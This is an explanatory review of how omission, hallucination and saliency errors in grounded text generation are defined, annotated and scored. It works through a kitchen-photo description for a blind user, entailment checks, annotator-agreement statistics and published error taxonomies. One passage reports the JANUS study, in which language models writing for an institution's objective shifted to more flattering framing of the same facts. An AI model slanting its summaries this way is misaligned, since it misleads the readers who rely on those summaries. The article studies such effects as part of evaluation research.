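# Omission, hallucination and saliency errors in grounded text generation: how they are defined, labelled and confused

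## What grounded generation is and how its content can go wrong

Grounded generation is the production of text whose content must be faithful to a given source. Examples include captioning an image, reporting a match from a table of statistics and summarising a document. Unlike a novelist's invented details, the content of such text can be wrong. The text can also have faults of form, such as bad grammar. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, calls faults of content semantic errors and sorts them by whether an editor would need to add, remove or replace something.

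Four terms recur in discussions of these errors. The source is the image, video, table, document or record that the text is about. A claim is the smallest piece of the text that a checker can judge to be supported or unsupported. A reference is a human-written text used in place of the source to score the output. The purpose is what the text is for and who will read it.

In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) define a text error as a countable instance of something that went wrong relative to the data, an external source of knowledge, or the communicative goal. Including the goal broadens the definition considerably. They call an otherwise acceptable formal text "contextually wrong" if the task was to write an informal one. They had planned a general catalogue of the errors that text-generating systems make, but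 gave up because the literature described so few. Of 71 conference papers from 2010, 2015 and 2020 that presented such a system, five contained an error analysis.

### A kitchen photograph

A blind person points a phone at the kitchen and asks for a description. The photo shows a pan on fire, a person reaching for a towel and a child standing in the doorway. These three facts are essential, meaning that a description missing any one of them fails this reader. The photo also shows blue tiles and a wall clock showing ten past four. There is no dog. The system's description makes four claims: the person reaches for a towel, the tiles are blue, the wall clock shows ten past four, and a dog lies on the floor.

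| Fact or claim | In the photo? | Essential? | In the description? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pan is on fire | yes | yes | no | omission |
| A person reaches for a towel | yes | yes | yes | conveyed |
| A child stands in the doorway | yes | yes | no | omission |
| The tiles are blue | yes | no | yes | saliency error |
| The clock shows ten past four | yes | no | yes | saliency error |
| A dog lies on the floor | no | no | yes | hallucination |

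The output conveys one essential fact and has two omissions, two saliency errors and one hallucination. An omission leaves out something the reader needed, and a hallucination states something the source contradicts or does not support. A saliency error states something that is visibly there but does not matter, which is a fault because it takes up room or attention. "Saliency" here means importance to the reader, not the gradient maps used to inspect neural networks.

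That makes five errors in a text of four claims, which is possible because the omissions are not in the text. An annotator can underline the words about the dog but has nothing to underline for the missing fire. Someone therefore has to list what the description should have contained before anyone can count the omissions.

Saliency errors are the easiest to dispute. "The tiles are blue" would not be a mistake on its own. It is a fault here because half of the description goes to the tiles and the clock while the pan burns. If nothing were on fire and the same person wanted to match some paint, the tiles would be essential and the towel unnecessary, but the dog would still be a hallucination. Real users' needs vary in much the same way. In its review of earlier research, *CANVAS* (2026) cites a finding by Stangl and colleagues that the information blind and low-vision people want from a description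 depends on the scenario and on where the image comes from.

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) reports a survey in which blind and low-vision people rated how often they met various errors in AI captions of products, from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very frequently"). Accurate captions that lacked critical information got the highest average, 3.82. The ratings are impressions, not counts from actual captions, and a product label is a simpler subject than a kitchen. A person who cannot see the photo may also struggle to notice that a caption has left out the fire or invented a dog. MacLeod and colleagues, whom *CANVAS* also cites, found that blind users put too much trust in captions phrased with certainty.

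Many accuracy scales have no place for the fire. The diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) illustrates its coding of accuracy with a photo of an overhead luggage bin. A description with no hallucinated detail scores 3. One that gets the seat number wrong scores 2, and one that also gets the colour of a suitcase wrong scores 1. The kitchen description, with its single dog, would score 2. Delete the dog and it would score 3, with the fire and the child still missing. (The researchers did a second round of coding to judge how well the tool had helped.)

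### Wrong relative to what

Calling the dog a hallucination assumes that the photo determines what counts as true, but the source used to judge truth differs between fields. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues argue that every hallucination label depends on a source of truth, usually an unnamed one, and they ask evaluators to specify it. A checker can then mark each claim true, false or unknown against that source.

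Evaluators also have to define what counts as one claim. "A brown dog lies on the floor" could be a single claim or three: there is a dog, it is brown, it is lying down. Liu and colleagues treat the split as a design decision for whoever builds the evaluation. The decision affects the totals, because if there is no dog, the sentence could count as one hallucination or three.

A claim can match the photo but be false in the real world. Suppose the kitchen clock stopped last week. "The wall clock shows ten past four" is still correct about the photo, but "it is ten past four" is a guess and probably wrong. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes this problem in computer-written reports of basketball games. Suppose the data records that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but does not name the city. A report that places the game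 in Memphis is very likely right, but the data does not guarantee it. The sentence is always an error if reports must be faithful to the data, but if they must be true of the real world, it is an error only on the rare occasions when a home game is played elsewhere.

They chose to check the text against real-world facts rather than the input data, for good reasons. Readers value inferences that go beyond the data, and annotators who know basketball find it easier to check claims against the facts than against the data files. Some systems also use so much outside material that nobody can list all their input data.

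These reasons look weaker for the kitchen photo. The user is asking about this room now, so the system must not report a dog that it inferred from what kitchens usually contain. Thomson and colleagues themselves suggest that where safety is at stake, a system may need to mark its inferences with a word like "probably".

A source can also be wrong. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that if a player scores three goals and the data records one, even a perfect system will write a false sentence. That sentence contains no hallucination when measured against its source.

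A reference causes a different problem because it contains only what one person selected from the source. If a sighted volunteer writes "someone grabs a towel as a pan burns" and descriptions are scored against that sentence, the tiles and the clock are as unsupported as the dog, and a better description would lose marks for mentioning the child. Thomson and colleagues make a similar complaint about scoring basketball reports against a few human-written ones, because there are many correct ways to tell the story of a game and no exact set of facts that a report must include.

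Omission depends more on a text's purpose than hallucination does. In a simple task, such as describing a restaurant from a handful of attributes, evaluators can count every attribute that the text leaves out. But a 300-word report cannot convey 1,000 data points, so Thomson and colleagues observe that omission in this sense is inevitable, and they treat the choice of content separately from accuracy. Photographs are harder to evaluate than tables of statistics because they have no finite list of facts. The kitchen photo also shows drawer handles, a light switch and the grain of the door. If leaving out any fact counted as an omission, every description would contain many omissions, so the term is useful only once someone has specified which facts are essential.

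A correct claim can still mislead because of what the text around it says or leaves out. One computer-written report said, in a passage about the Grizzlies, that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team, and Thomson and colleagues count the sentence as a context error. A milder example is "A person reaches for a towel" in the kitchen description. The sentence is true, and the table above marks it as conveyed, but without any mention of the fire, it sounds like the person is drying their hands.

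van Miltenburg and colleagues are wary of the words "hallucination" and "omission" themselves. They think both describe a process inside the system, and a reader who has only the output cannot tell how an error came about. (They add that "hallucination" may be a needless anthropomorphism that trivialises mental illness.) The warning about process is fair, but the words do less harm as labels for the text alone. The dog is a hallucination in that sense whether the system misread a rug or produced the animal out of habit.

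### Agreement corrected for chance

Annotators have to judge whether the tiles matter and, in a blurry photo, whether the shape on the floor is a dog. Before relying on such labels, researchers check how often independent annotators agree. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but it overstates how reliable the labels are, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time.

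In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. The items could be claims from image descriptions, with 1 meaning "hallucination".

The table counts the claims by the pair of labels they received.

| | Owen: hallucination | Owen: no hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Meg: hallucination | 1 claim | 1 claim |
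| Meg: no hallucination | 3 claims | 5 claims |

They agree on six claims out of ten. But Meg says "hallucination" 20% of the time and Owen 40%. If each had scattered labels at random at those rates, both would say "hallucination" on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of claims and both would say "no hallucination" on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so chance alone would give 56% agreement. Cohen's kappa asks how much of the remaining room they used:

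κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.09

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Meg and Owen's agreement is barely above chance. Of the five claims in the table that at least one of them called a hallucination, both called only one a hallucination.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

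α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all twenty (six 1s and fourteen 0s) differ, which is (2 × 6 × 14) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or roughly 0.095.

The two results are close but not identical, because kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies while alpha pools them. Meg and Owen's case shows that *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) goes slightly too far in describing the coefficients as equivalent when two annotators have labelled everything. According to *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio), alpha is nearly the same as Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the labels. Alpha's practical advantage is that it handles any number of annotators, tolerates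 missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Somebody has to decide how much worse, though, and different decisions give different values from the same data.

Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a label that fits 95% of items. Two annotators who apply it at random at that rate will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Hallucination labels can easily be this skewed, since a good system produces few hallucinations. However, when labels are this skewed, kappa can be low even though the annotators agree on nearly everything.

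There is no settled threshold for acceptable agreement between annotators. Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention an alpha of 0.8 as one possible threshold for annotation guidelines, and Artstein and Poesio refer to an accepted threshold of 0.67. James notes that the popular verbal scales, which run from "poor" to "almost perfect", have no universally accepted cut-offs.

High agreement between annotators would not prove the labels right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and still be objectively wrong. For example, two sighted annotators might always agree that a blind reader wants to know what time the clock shows, and both be wrong.

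## Defining the three categories by support and importance

The labels in the kitchen example depend on two judgements, whether the photo supports a claim and whether the reader needs it. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) examines the first judgement for a simple task, in which a system must turn a short list of facts into a sentence without leaving any out. In his running example, the source lists three facts about a place, x: it is a restaurant, it serves Italian food, and its prices are low. "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" conveys all three and adds nothing. He finds that earlier researchers disagree about how to classify sentences that get this wrong.

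### Checking entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, count a text as correct if it mentions all the input facts and only those. They check this with a natural language inference model, which takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis. The model estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true too), contradicts it, or does neither. After turning each fact into a plain sentence, they run two checks:

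1. To find omissions, they use the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. Any fact that the text does not entail is an omission.
2. To find hallucinations, they join all the facts into one premise and use the whole text as the hypothesis. If the facts do not entail the text, it contains a hallucination.

In their example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives a probability of 0.97 that the text entails the location, so that fact passes. It gives only 0.04 that the text entails that Blue Spice is a pub, so that fact is labelled an omission. The model also gives a probability of 0.11 that the two facts together entail the text, because neither mentions children, so the text is labelled a hallucination. The first check identifies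 which fact is missing, but the second shows only that something in the text lacks support.

On short restaurant descriptions, this method gave the same verdict (correct, omission, hallucination or both) as a handcrafted script 91% of the time. It agreed less with crowdworkers' ratings on a more varied dataset, but when Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged that their method had been right in 42.

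They note in a footnote that the two-way check suits only tasks in which the system has to express every input fact. If the system has to choose among the facts, an evaluator can either check only for hallucinations or supply the chosen facts and run both checks against those.

### Contradicted or merely unsupported

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides hallucinations by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine and the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, a summary includes the claim that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the source does not mention China. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true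 and even provide useful background. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate them more in open-ended conversation than in summaries or reports of data.

The claim that a dog is lying on the kitchen floor could be either an intrinsic or an extrinsic hallucination. It is intrinsic if the photo shows the whole floor and it is empty, but extrinsic if a counter hides the spot where the dog is supposed to be.

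Researchers disagree about whether a merely unsupported claim should count as a hallucination. The image benchmark *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) counts factual claims as hallucinations if an annotator cannot verify them from the image. Liu and colleagues formally define hallucinations as false claims only, and want evaluators to mark other unsupported claims as unknown. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that most measured faithfulness to the input, but were generally vague about whether a claim had to contradict the input or only be unverifiable. Counting unverifiable claims as hallucinations suits the blind user in the kitchen, who can't check whether the dog is behind the counter.

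### Too weak, too strong, independent or contradictory

Van Deemter combines the two approaches. He asks whether the input entails the output, whether the output entails the input and, if neither holds, whether they contradict each other. The table applies these questions to four faulty sentences about the Italian restaurant.

| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|
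| "x is an Italian restaurant" | omission | no category | too weak |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | too strong |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | both | extrinsic | logically independent |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | both | intrinsic | contradictory |

Dušek and Kasner's labels do not distinguish the last two sentences, even though the veggie restaurant may exist and the Norwegian one does not. Ji and colleagues' labels do not distinguish the two veggie sentences, even though the shorter one also omits the food and the price. Van Deemter objects that errors grouped together in this way would carry different risks in real life.

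His categories also apply to numbers. If the source says the temperature is above 22 degrees, "above 21" is too weak, "above 23" is too strong, "below 25" is independent and "below 22" is contradictory. He adds subtypes for tautologies ("x is Italian or not") and for sentences that contradict themselves ("x is a veggie steak restaurant").

The scheme is difficult to apply. "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if a restaurant can have just one cuisine, and that assumption is not among the three facts. An inference model can also get the relation wrong. In the Blue Spice example, the model gave a probability of 0.72 that the sentence about children contradicted the facts, although plenty of riverside pubs admit children. This error doesn't affect Dušek and Kasner's method, which only checks for entailment, but it would put the sentence in the wrong category under van Deemter's scheme. *Automatically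 Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (Calò, 2026), a thesis that van Deemter co-supervised, reports the first use of a logic-based framework for hallucination in real data-to-text domains. Human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, while language models showed some promise.

The scheme also gives one label to a whole text, however many errors it contains. Van Deemter points out that "x is a Norwegian restaurant" gets the same label as the affordable Norwegian version, although the first also omits the price. "The cat is on the mat" gets the same label as "x is a veggie restaurant". He thinks these limits are acceptable as long as people know about them. They would be a serious problem for the kitchen description, which is contradictory because of the dog and would remain so even if it also reported the fire and the child.

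### Why captions need another condition

Van Deemter says his analysis applies in full only if the task is to express all the information in the input. For captions and summaries, he keeps the requirement that the output must follow from the input, because a caption should be faithful to its picture. The reverse requirement, that the input must follow from the output, needs what he calls "nontrivial modification". Without it, every caption would count as too weak, because captions and summaries have to include only the most important parts of the input.

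Requiring only that the essential facts follow from the output partly fixes the test, and Dušek and Kasner's footnote amounts to much the same requirement. The revised test detects the missing fire and the missing child, but not the unnecessary detail about the tiles, because adding true statements to a text never removes anything it already entails. A description could report the fire, the towel and the child, then give the colour of every tile in the room, and still pass in both directions.

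To treat the tiles as a fault, an evaluator must therefore also require that the claims be ones the reader needs. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a similar rule for conversation. His maxims for cooperative speakers, listed in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014), include being as informative as the exchange requires and not being "more informative than is required".

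### The three categories as sets

Set notation makes these conditions explicit. It is an expository device and does not come from any of the works above.

- V is the set of all claims that the source supports.
- E is the essential part of V, for a given purpose and reader.
- G is the set of claims that the generated text makes.

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", and the backslash means "minus", so E \ G contains whatever is in E but not in G.

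| Category | Set | In the kitchen description |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyed | G ∩ E | the towel |
| Omissions | E \ G | the fire, the child |
| Saliency errors | (G ∩ V) \ E | the tiles, the clock |
| Hallucinations | G \ V | the dog |

The drawer handles are in V but in neither E nor G, so the description is right to leave them out.

Every claim in G is either conveyed, a saliency error or a hallucination. The kitchen description has one conveyed claim, two saliency errors and one hallucination, for a total of four claims. Every item in E is either conveyed or omitted. In the kitchen example, one is conveyed and two are omitted, for a total of three essential facts. Only the towel is counted in both totals. But if the description has room for only four claims, saliency errors and omissions are linked, because replacing the tiles with the fire removes one of each.

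An empty description has no hallucinations or saliency errors, but it omits all of E. A description that listed all of V would have no omissions or hallucinations, but it would be too long to read in full.

If the task is to express everything in the source, E and V are the same set, so there can be no saliency errors and the definitions reduce to Dušek and Kasner's "all and only". *HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations, fits this special case in how it treats omission. It counts missing details as an error only when the task requires a complete representation of the input, although it classifies them as a type of hallucination.

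The set definitions do not specify how to decide what belongs in E. They also treat claims as separate items, even when one mistake causes two errors. For example, "The sink is on fire" adds a hallucination to G and leaves the burning pan in E \ G.

### What changes with the question

E does not appear in the definition of a hallucination. An annotator who has the photo and the description can label the dog without knowing who asked for the description or why. Omissions and saliency errors both depend on E, which is why the tiles would be no error for a user matching paint. If the user had asked what time it was, the labels for the clock would change:

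| | User asks for a description | User asks the time |
|---|---|---|
| The text gives the clock's time | saliency error | conveyed |
| The text leaves out the clock's time | no error | omission |
| The text reports a dog | hallucination | hallucination |

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) has the same asymmetry in its definitions. A missing object counts as an error only if it is one of the "objects of relevance", whereas hallucination depends on whether the object is in the scene.

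E can also include facts the user didn't ask about. If a user asks the time when there is a fire in the kitchen, "ten past four" answers the question, but almost anyone in that kitchen would find the reply inadequate. The fire belongs in E whatever the user asked, and an evaluator who derives E from the wording of the request will miss it.

The claim that hallucination depends only on V also needs qualifying, because someone has to decide how generous V should be. Van Deemter describes a pilot study in which experts apply his analysis to advertisements. Some texts add phrases like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", which no input fact supports. He and his colleagues encourage the annotators to accept these because a customer could hardly prove them false in court. This decision about purpose determines which claims count as supported. Once the evaluators have fixed V, the reader's needs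 no longer affect the hallucination label.

### Where set membership is too crude

Vague words are hard to classify this way because a set either contains a claim or does not. Dušek and Kasner found that their method rejected "cheap" as a description of a restaurant whose price range was "less than £20". Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. In the kitchen example, one annotator might put "a small fire" in V and another might leave it out, even though they agree about what the photo shows. Figures of speech cause similar problems, since a checker that interprets them literally could mark "wall-to-wall sunshine" as a hallucination in text generated from weather data.

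Hedged statements need their own rule. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* tells its annotators not to mark expressions such as "it looks like" as hallucinations, since expressing uncertainty is desirable. Read literally, that rule would let a system escape the label by hedging every sentence. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, but their definition can handle only falsifiable hedges like "70% likely", not a plain "likely".

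Importance comes in degrees too, but an item is either in E or not. The fire and the child count as one omission each, although missing the fire is surely worse. An evaluator could give each item a weight and add up the weights of the missing ones, which would at least rank descriptions more sensibly, but someone would still have to choose the weights. Van Deemter makes a related point about texts that advise doctors, where the evaluator also has to determine whether an error is medically significant.

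The sets also ignore order and length. According to the table above, a description conveys the fire even if four sentences about the tiles come first.

### Misleading by silence and by half-truth

The hardest cases for the sets are texts that leave readers with a false belief that no sentence states. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane. Listeners expect a forecast to mention any approaching hurricane, so they conclude that there is none. If the hurricane arrives, the forecast has misinformed them without making a false claim. The kitchen user would likewise conclude that no pan is on fire if the description does not mention one. Nobody would conclude that the drawers have no handles, because nobody expects a description to mention them. The missing fire is in the sets as an omission, but the resulting belief that nothing is wrong is not in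 them.

A half-truth uses a true statement to lead the reader to a false conclusion. In an example by Sakama and colleagues, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company, but not that the company is almost bankrupt. Mary concludes, as he hoped, that he has a stable income. The kitchen description has a similar effect when it mentions the towel but not the fire.

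Their definitions of withholding information and of half-truth both require an intention. A speaker who withholds information knows the fact and wants the hearer not to believe it, and a speaker who tells a half-truth expects and wants the hearer to draw the false conclusion. This condition suits John but is awkward for a captioning system that may have failed to detect the flames. Van Deemter's adaptation of their logic drops the intention. For the hurricane, it requires only that the fact is true, that the text does not convey it, and that the hearer believes the text would have conveyed it.

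Other researchers also define misleading texts by their effect. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, measures how far the interpretation a message encourages departs from the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the message's individual statements are true. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a test for news previews (a headline and an image). A language model describes what a reader would understand from the preview alone, and then from the full article. The preview counts as misleading if the two descriptions differ substantially about what happened or what it implies. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article is about public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants.

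Li and colleagues built a set of 6,000 labelled previews this way, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They kept only previews that two models labelled the same way, which excluded doubtful cases. Human annotators agreed closely with the labels. Even on these clear cases, a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised only 42% of the misleading previews, and a version about thirty times larger recognised 76%. For some previews, rewriting the headline did not solve the problem because the image itself was misleading.

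Unnecessary details can mislead, as missing ones can. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes a type of bias in which an article adds background that is unnecessary for understanding the event but likely to shape readers' moral judgement. Suppose the kitchen photo also showed an empty wine bottle, and the description mentioned it. A reader might conclude that the person at the stove was drunk, but the bottle would belong with the tiles in the sets, as a true but unnecessary detail.

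A text can even keep all the essential facts, add nothing false and still be slanted in ways that the sets cannot show. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with an objective, such as increasing enrolment. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the objective made almost no difference to which facts appeared. The largest average shift in the selection score was 0.03, whereas dropping one adverse fact would move it by 0.33. But the favourable facts moved towards the front, and the wording became more flattering in all 12 configurations. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". GPT-5.4 had an average selection shift of zero and a framing shift of 0.20, on a scale where each mention of a fact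 scores between −1 and 1. These scores describe the wording of the summaries, not what readers went on to believe.

One remedy would be to apply the hallucination test to readers' conclusions as well as the claims in the text. That would catch the hurricane, the permanent position and perhaps the wine bottle. But different readers draw different conclusions, so the hallucination label would depend on the reader too, and an annotator could no longer assign it from the photo and the text alone. Philosophers face a similar difficulty with human speakers. In *Lying and Misleading in Discourse*, Stokke argues that whether an utterance is a lie or merely misleading sometimes depends on the question the speakers are trying to answer.

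## How published schemes divide the same errors

Few published schemes divide errors the way the sets do. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, compared 15 schemes and found "virtually complete agreement" at the top level, but on a different trio: omission, addition and substitution. An omission leaves out content from the input, an addition puts in content that the input lacks, and a substitution conveys a piece of the input wrongly. (They use "addition" in place of "hallucination".)

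### How the consensus lost unimportant content

Seven of the 15 schemes came from an earlier survey by Huidrom and Belz, three from a keyword search and one from a citation. They already knew the other four. Ten schemes were for machine translation, three for summaries (one of them of program code) and two for data-to-text generation. None was for images. The large share of translation schemes may explain a lot about how the set divides errors, because a translation normally has to carry over everything in the original, so saliency errors don't arise.

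Huidrom and Belz merged the schemes in two passes. In the first, they removed errors of form and categories tied to one task, then grouped categories that had the same scope under different names, which gave 40 error types. They added the heading "Content Substitution" themselves for completeness, so the agreement on that branch comes partly from their own choice, though many of the schemes had categories that fit under it, such as mistranslation. In the second, they combined categories that were merely similar and turned properties that any error can have, such as severity, into separate labels, which left 15 types.

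In the kitchen description, the missing fire is an omission and the dog is an addition, but the blue tiles have no label. The definition of omission accounts for importance by covering only input content that "should be rendered", but no category covers input content that should have been left out. An editor would delete the tiles, which is the repair Huidrom and Belz prescribe for an addition, but the tiles don't meet their definition of an addition because they are in the photo.

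At least two of the original schemes did have a label for such content. PolyTope, a 2020 scheme for summaries by Huang and colleagues, has an "addition" label for unnecessary and irrelevant snippets from the source, which is almost exactly a saliency error. It also has "omission" for a missing key point and two "inaccuracy" labels, one for misrepresented source content and one for false content from outside the source. PolyTope thus has all three categories in substance, partly under other names. A scheme by Mahmud and colleagues for automatically written code comments has labels for unnecessary details about files and data structures.

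Huidrom and Belz put these labels under "addition", next to other schemes' labels for hallucination, and defined an addition as content that is not in the input. An annotator using the merged scheme can no longer record what PolyTope's annotators could. They acknowledge that judging omissions is different in tasks like summarisation, and that they had not yet tested the scheme.

Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi first used the 2023 error scheme in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (2024), where they dropped substitution and added repetition. Fifteen annotators checked 450 short texts by 15 systems. Each text had to express between one and seven triples, which are facts in the form subject, predicate, object. If the input had "youthclub" and the text had "youth team", annotators marked an omission in the input and an addition in the text. They did the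 same when a text shortened "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen" to "hotel bella sky copenhagen", so leaving out "AC" counted as both an omission and an addition. The 2023 definitions had explicitly ruled out splitting a substitution into these two errors.

The annotators found 289 omissions, 306 additions and 27 repetitions. Systems with more omissions also tended to have more additions (a correlation of 0.72). Huidrom and colleagues suggest a common cause, perhaps that neural systems overcompensate for omissions. The labelling rule may also produce some of the correlation, since it counts every wrong word as both an omission and an addition. The totals do not show how many errors came in such pairs. Huidrom's later thesis again lists substitution among the three main types.

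### REO's three scores for captions

Captioning researchers tried a three-way split of their own quite early. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *REO-Relevance, Extraness, Omission*, replaced the usual single quality score with three, which a program computes as follows:

1. A detector finds 36 salient regions in the image. A model turns each region into a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space shared with words.
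2. For each region, the program takes a weighted average of the caption's word vectors, giving most weight to the words that best match the region. Call the result a.
3. The ground truth for that region, g, is either the region's own vector or the same kind of average computed from a human-written reference.
4. Relevance is the cosine similarity of a and g, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction.
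5. For extraness, the program keeps only the part of a at right angles to g, which is a⊥ = a − (a·g / ‖g‖²) g. It then measures the distance between a and a⊥. If they are close together, nearly everything in the caption is extra, so a high score means little extra content.
6. For omission, a and g swap places. A high score again means few errors.

The program averages each score over the regions.

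The three scores are less distinct than their names imply, because they all measure how much the caption and the ground truth overlap. For example, let a = (3, 4) and g = (5, 0). The part of a at right angles to g is (0, 4), which is 3 away from a. With the vectors swapped, the part of g at right angles to a is (3.2, −2.4), which is also 3 away from g. The cosine similarity is 0.6, or 3 divided by the vectors' length of 5. In practice the scores differ somewhat, because real vectors vary in length and REO uses a distance that allows for correlated features.

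Extraness also mixes several faults. One caption that Jiang and colleagues examine mentions something the image does not show, which is a hallucination. Another repeats "a crowd watches" three times. The crowd is relevant to the image, but the repetition lowered the caption's extraness score when the ground truth included human references. True details that a reference leaves out, such as the kitchen tiles, also count as extra. If the ground truth is the image alone, "blue tiles" should match the region that shows them, so mentioning them is not a fault. Neither version of the score measures whether the reader needs to know about the tiles.

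With both the image and references as ground truth, REO scores matched human ratings more closely than older metrics did. On one dataset, its omission score had a rank correlation of 0.53 with human ratings of correctness, compared with 0.42 for the best older metric. With the image alone, all three REO scores did worse than every older metric on a second dataset. In both cases, people gave a single overall rating, so these results show that REO tracks quality but not that it distinguishes between kinds of error. The evidence that it does is weaker. Jiang and colleagues identified the extra and missing content in a sample of captions by hand, and illustrate the comparison with two captions for which REO's error vectors were similar to theirs.

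### What "irrelevant" means

In *AGIC*, Sai Teja, Urlana and Mishra (2025) tested an image captioning method that amplifies the parts of an image a model attends to most. They sorted the errors in a sample of its captions into hallucination, omission, irrelevance and ambiguity, which looks closer to the division into omission, hallucination and saliency errors. Their "irrelevance" label covers some hallucinations as well as what sound like saliency errors, because they define it as information that is "off-topic or not grounded in the image".

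Their example does too. The caption describes two women passing a black door, but according to the note beside it, there is no black door, only a white wall. The human reference mentions a door in a white wall, so perhaps only the colour is wrong. Their example of a hallucination is a caption that adds dogs to a photo of a man surrounded by cats. It is hard to see why the dogs and the black door should get different labels.

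Across two datasets, Sai Teja and colleagues counted 26 omissions, 18 hallucinations, nine ambiguities and six cases of irrelevance. If all six cases of irrelevance resemble the black door, they are hallucinations too, which makes 24 hallucinations and no recorded saliency errors. Confusingly, they also had people rate the captions for "relevancy", which they define by how pertinent and salient the information is to the image's main content. This is importance in the sense of the sets. The captions scored well on it, averaging 4.26 out of 5, but that score and the low count of irrelevance errors measure different things.

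*A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines object hallucination as generating "non-existent or irrelevant objects", and specifies that these are objects "that do not appear in the visual input". Even an irrelevant object therefore has to be absent from the input, so "irrelevant" adds little to the definition. Without the second phrase, the kitchen tiles would count as a hallucination.

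*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of compressed models, uses one label, "Object Blindness", for both omitting something important and reporting something unimportant. The label applies when a model misses a prominent object and either names an irrelevant one or claims that nothing is visible. A model that reported the tiles and missed the fire would make one error under this scheme but two under the sets, an omission and a saliency error. Each failure gets one main label, for the fault that would make the answer correct if it alone were fixed. This suits short answers better than descriptions, which can contain several separate errors.

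Two video benchmarks compare captions with a list of events. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025) counts missing, incorrectly described and hallucinated events separately, but it defines a hallucinated event as any event absent from the list. A caption that says the person in the kitchen glanced at the clock would therefore contain a hallucination if nobody listed the glance, even if it really happened. *NOAH* (2025) also checks events against a list, but its instructions exempt minor additions about colour, clothing or surroundings unless they contradict the listed events. Mentioning blue tiles would not count as an error, and inventing a colour might not either if the list doesn't contradict it.

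### Hallucination as a name for other errors

Many researchers who work on image descriptions exclude omissions. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists missing objects as one of two ways in which a model's text can be inconsistent with an image, but sets them aside because people notice them less easily. For a blind user, that is a reason to check for them. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* also excludes omissions, because it tests whether a text is correct, not whether it is complete.

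*ZINA* (2025) has six labels, all for types of hallucination. If a caption mentions two red apples and the image shows three, the annotator marks "two" as a number hallucination. An annotator whose scheme includes an omission label might instead say that the caption omits an apple. Under *ZINA*'s labels, an omission can be counted only if it makes a word in the caption wrong, so a caption that never mentions the apples gets no label for leaving them out.

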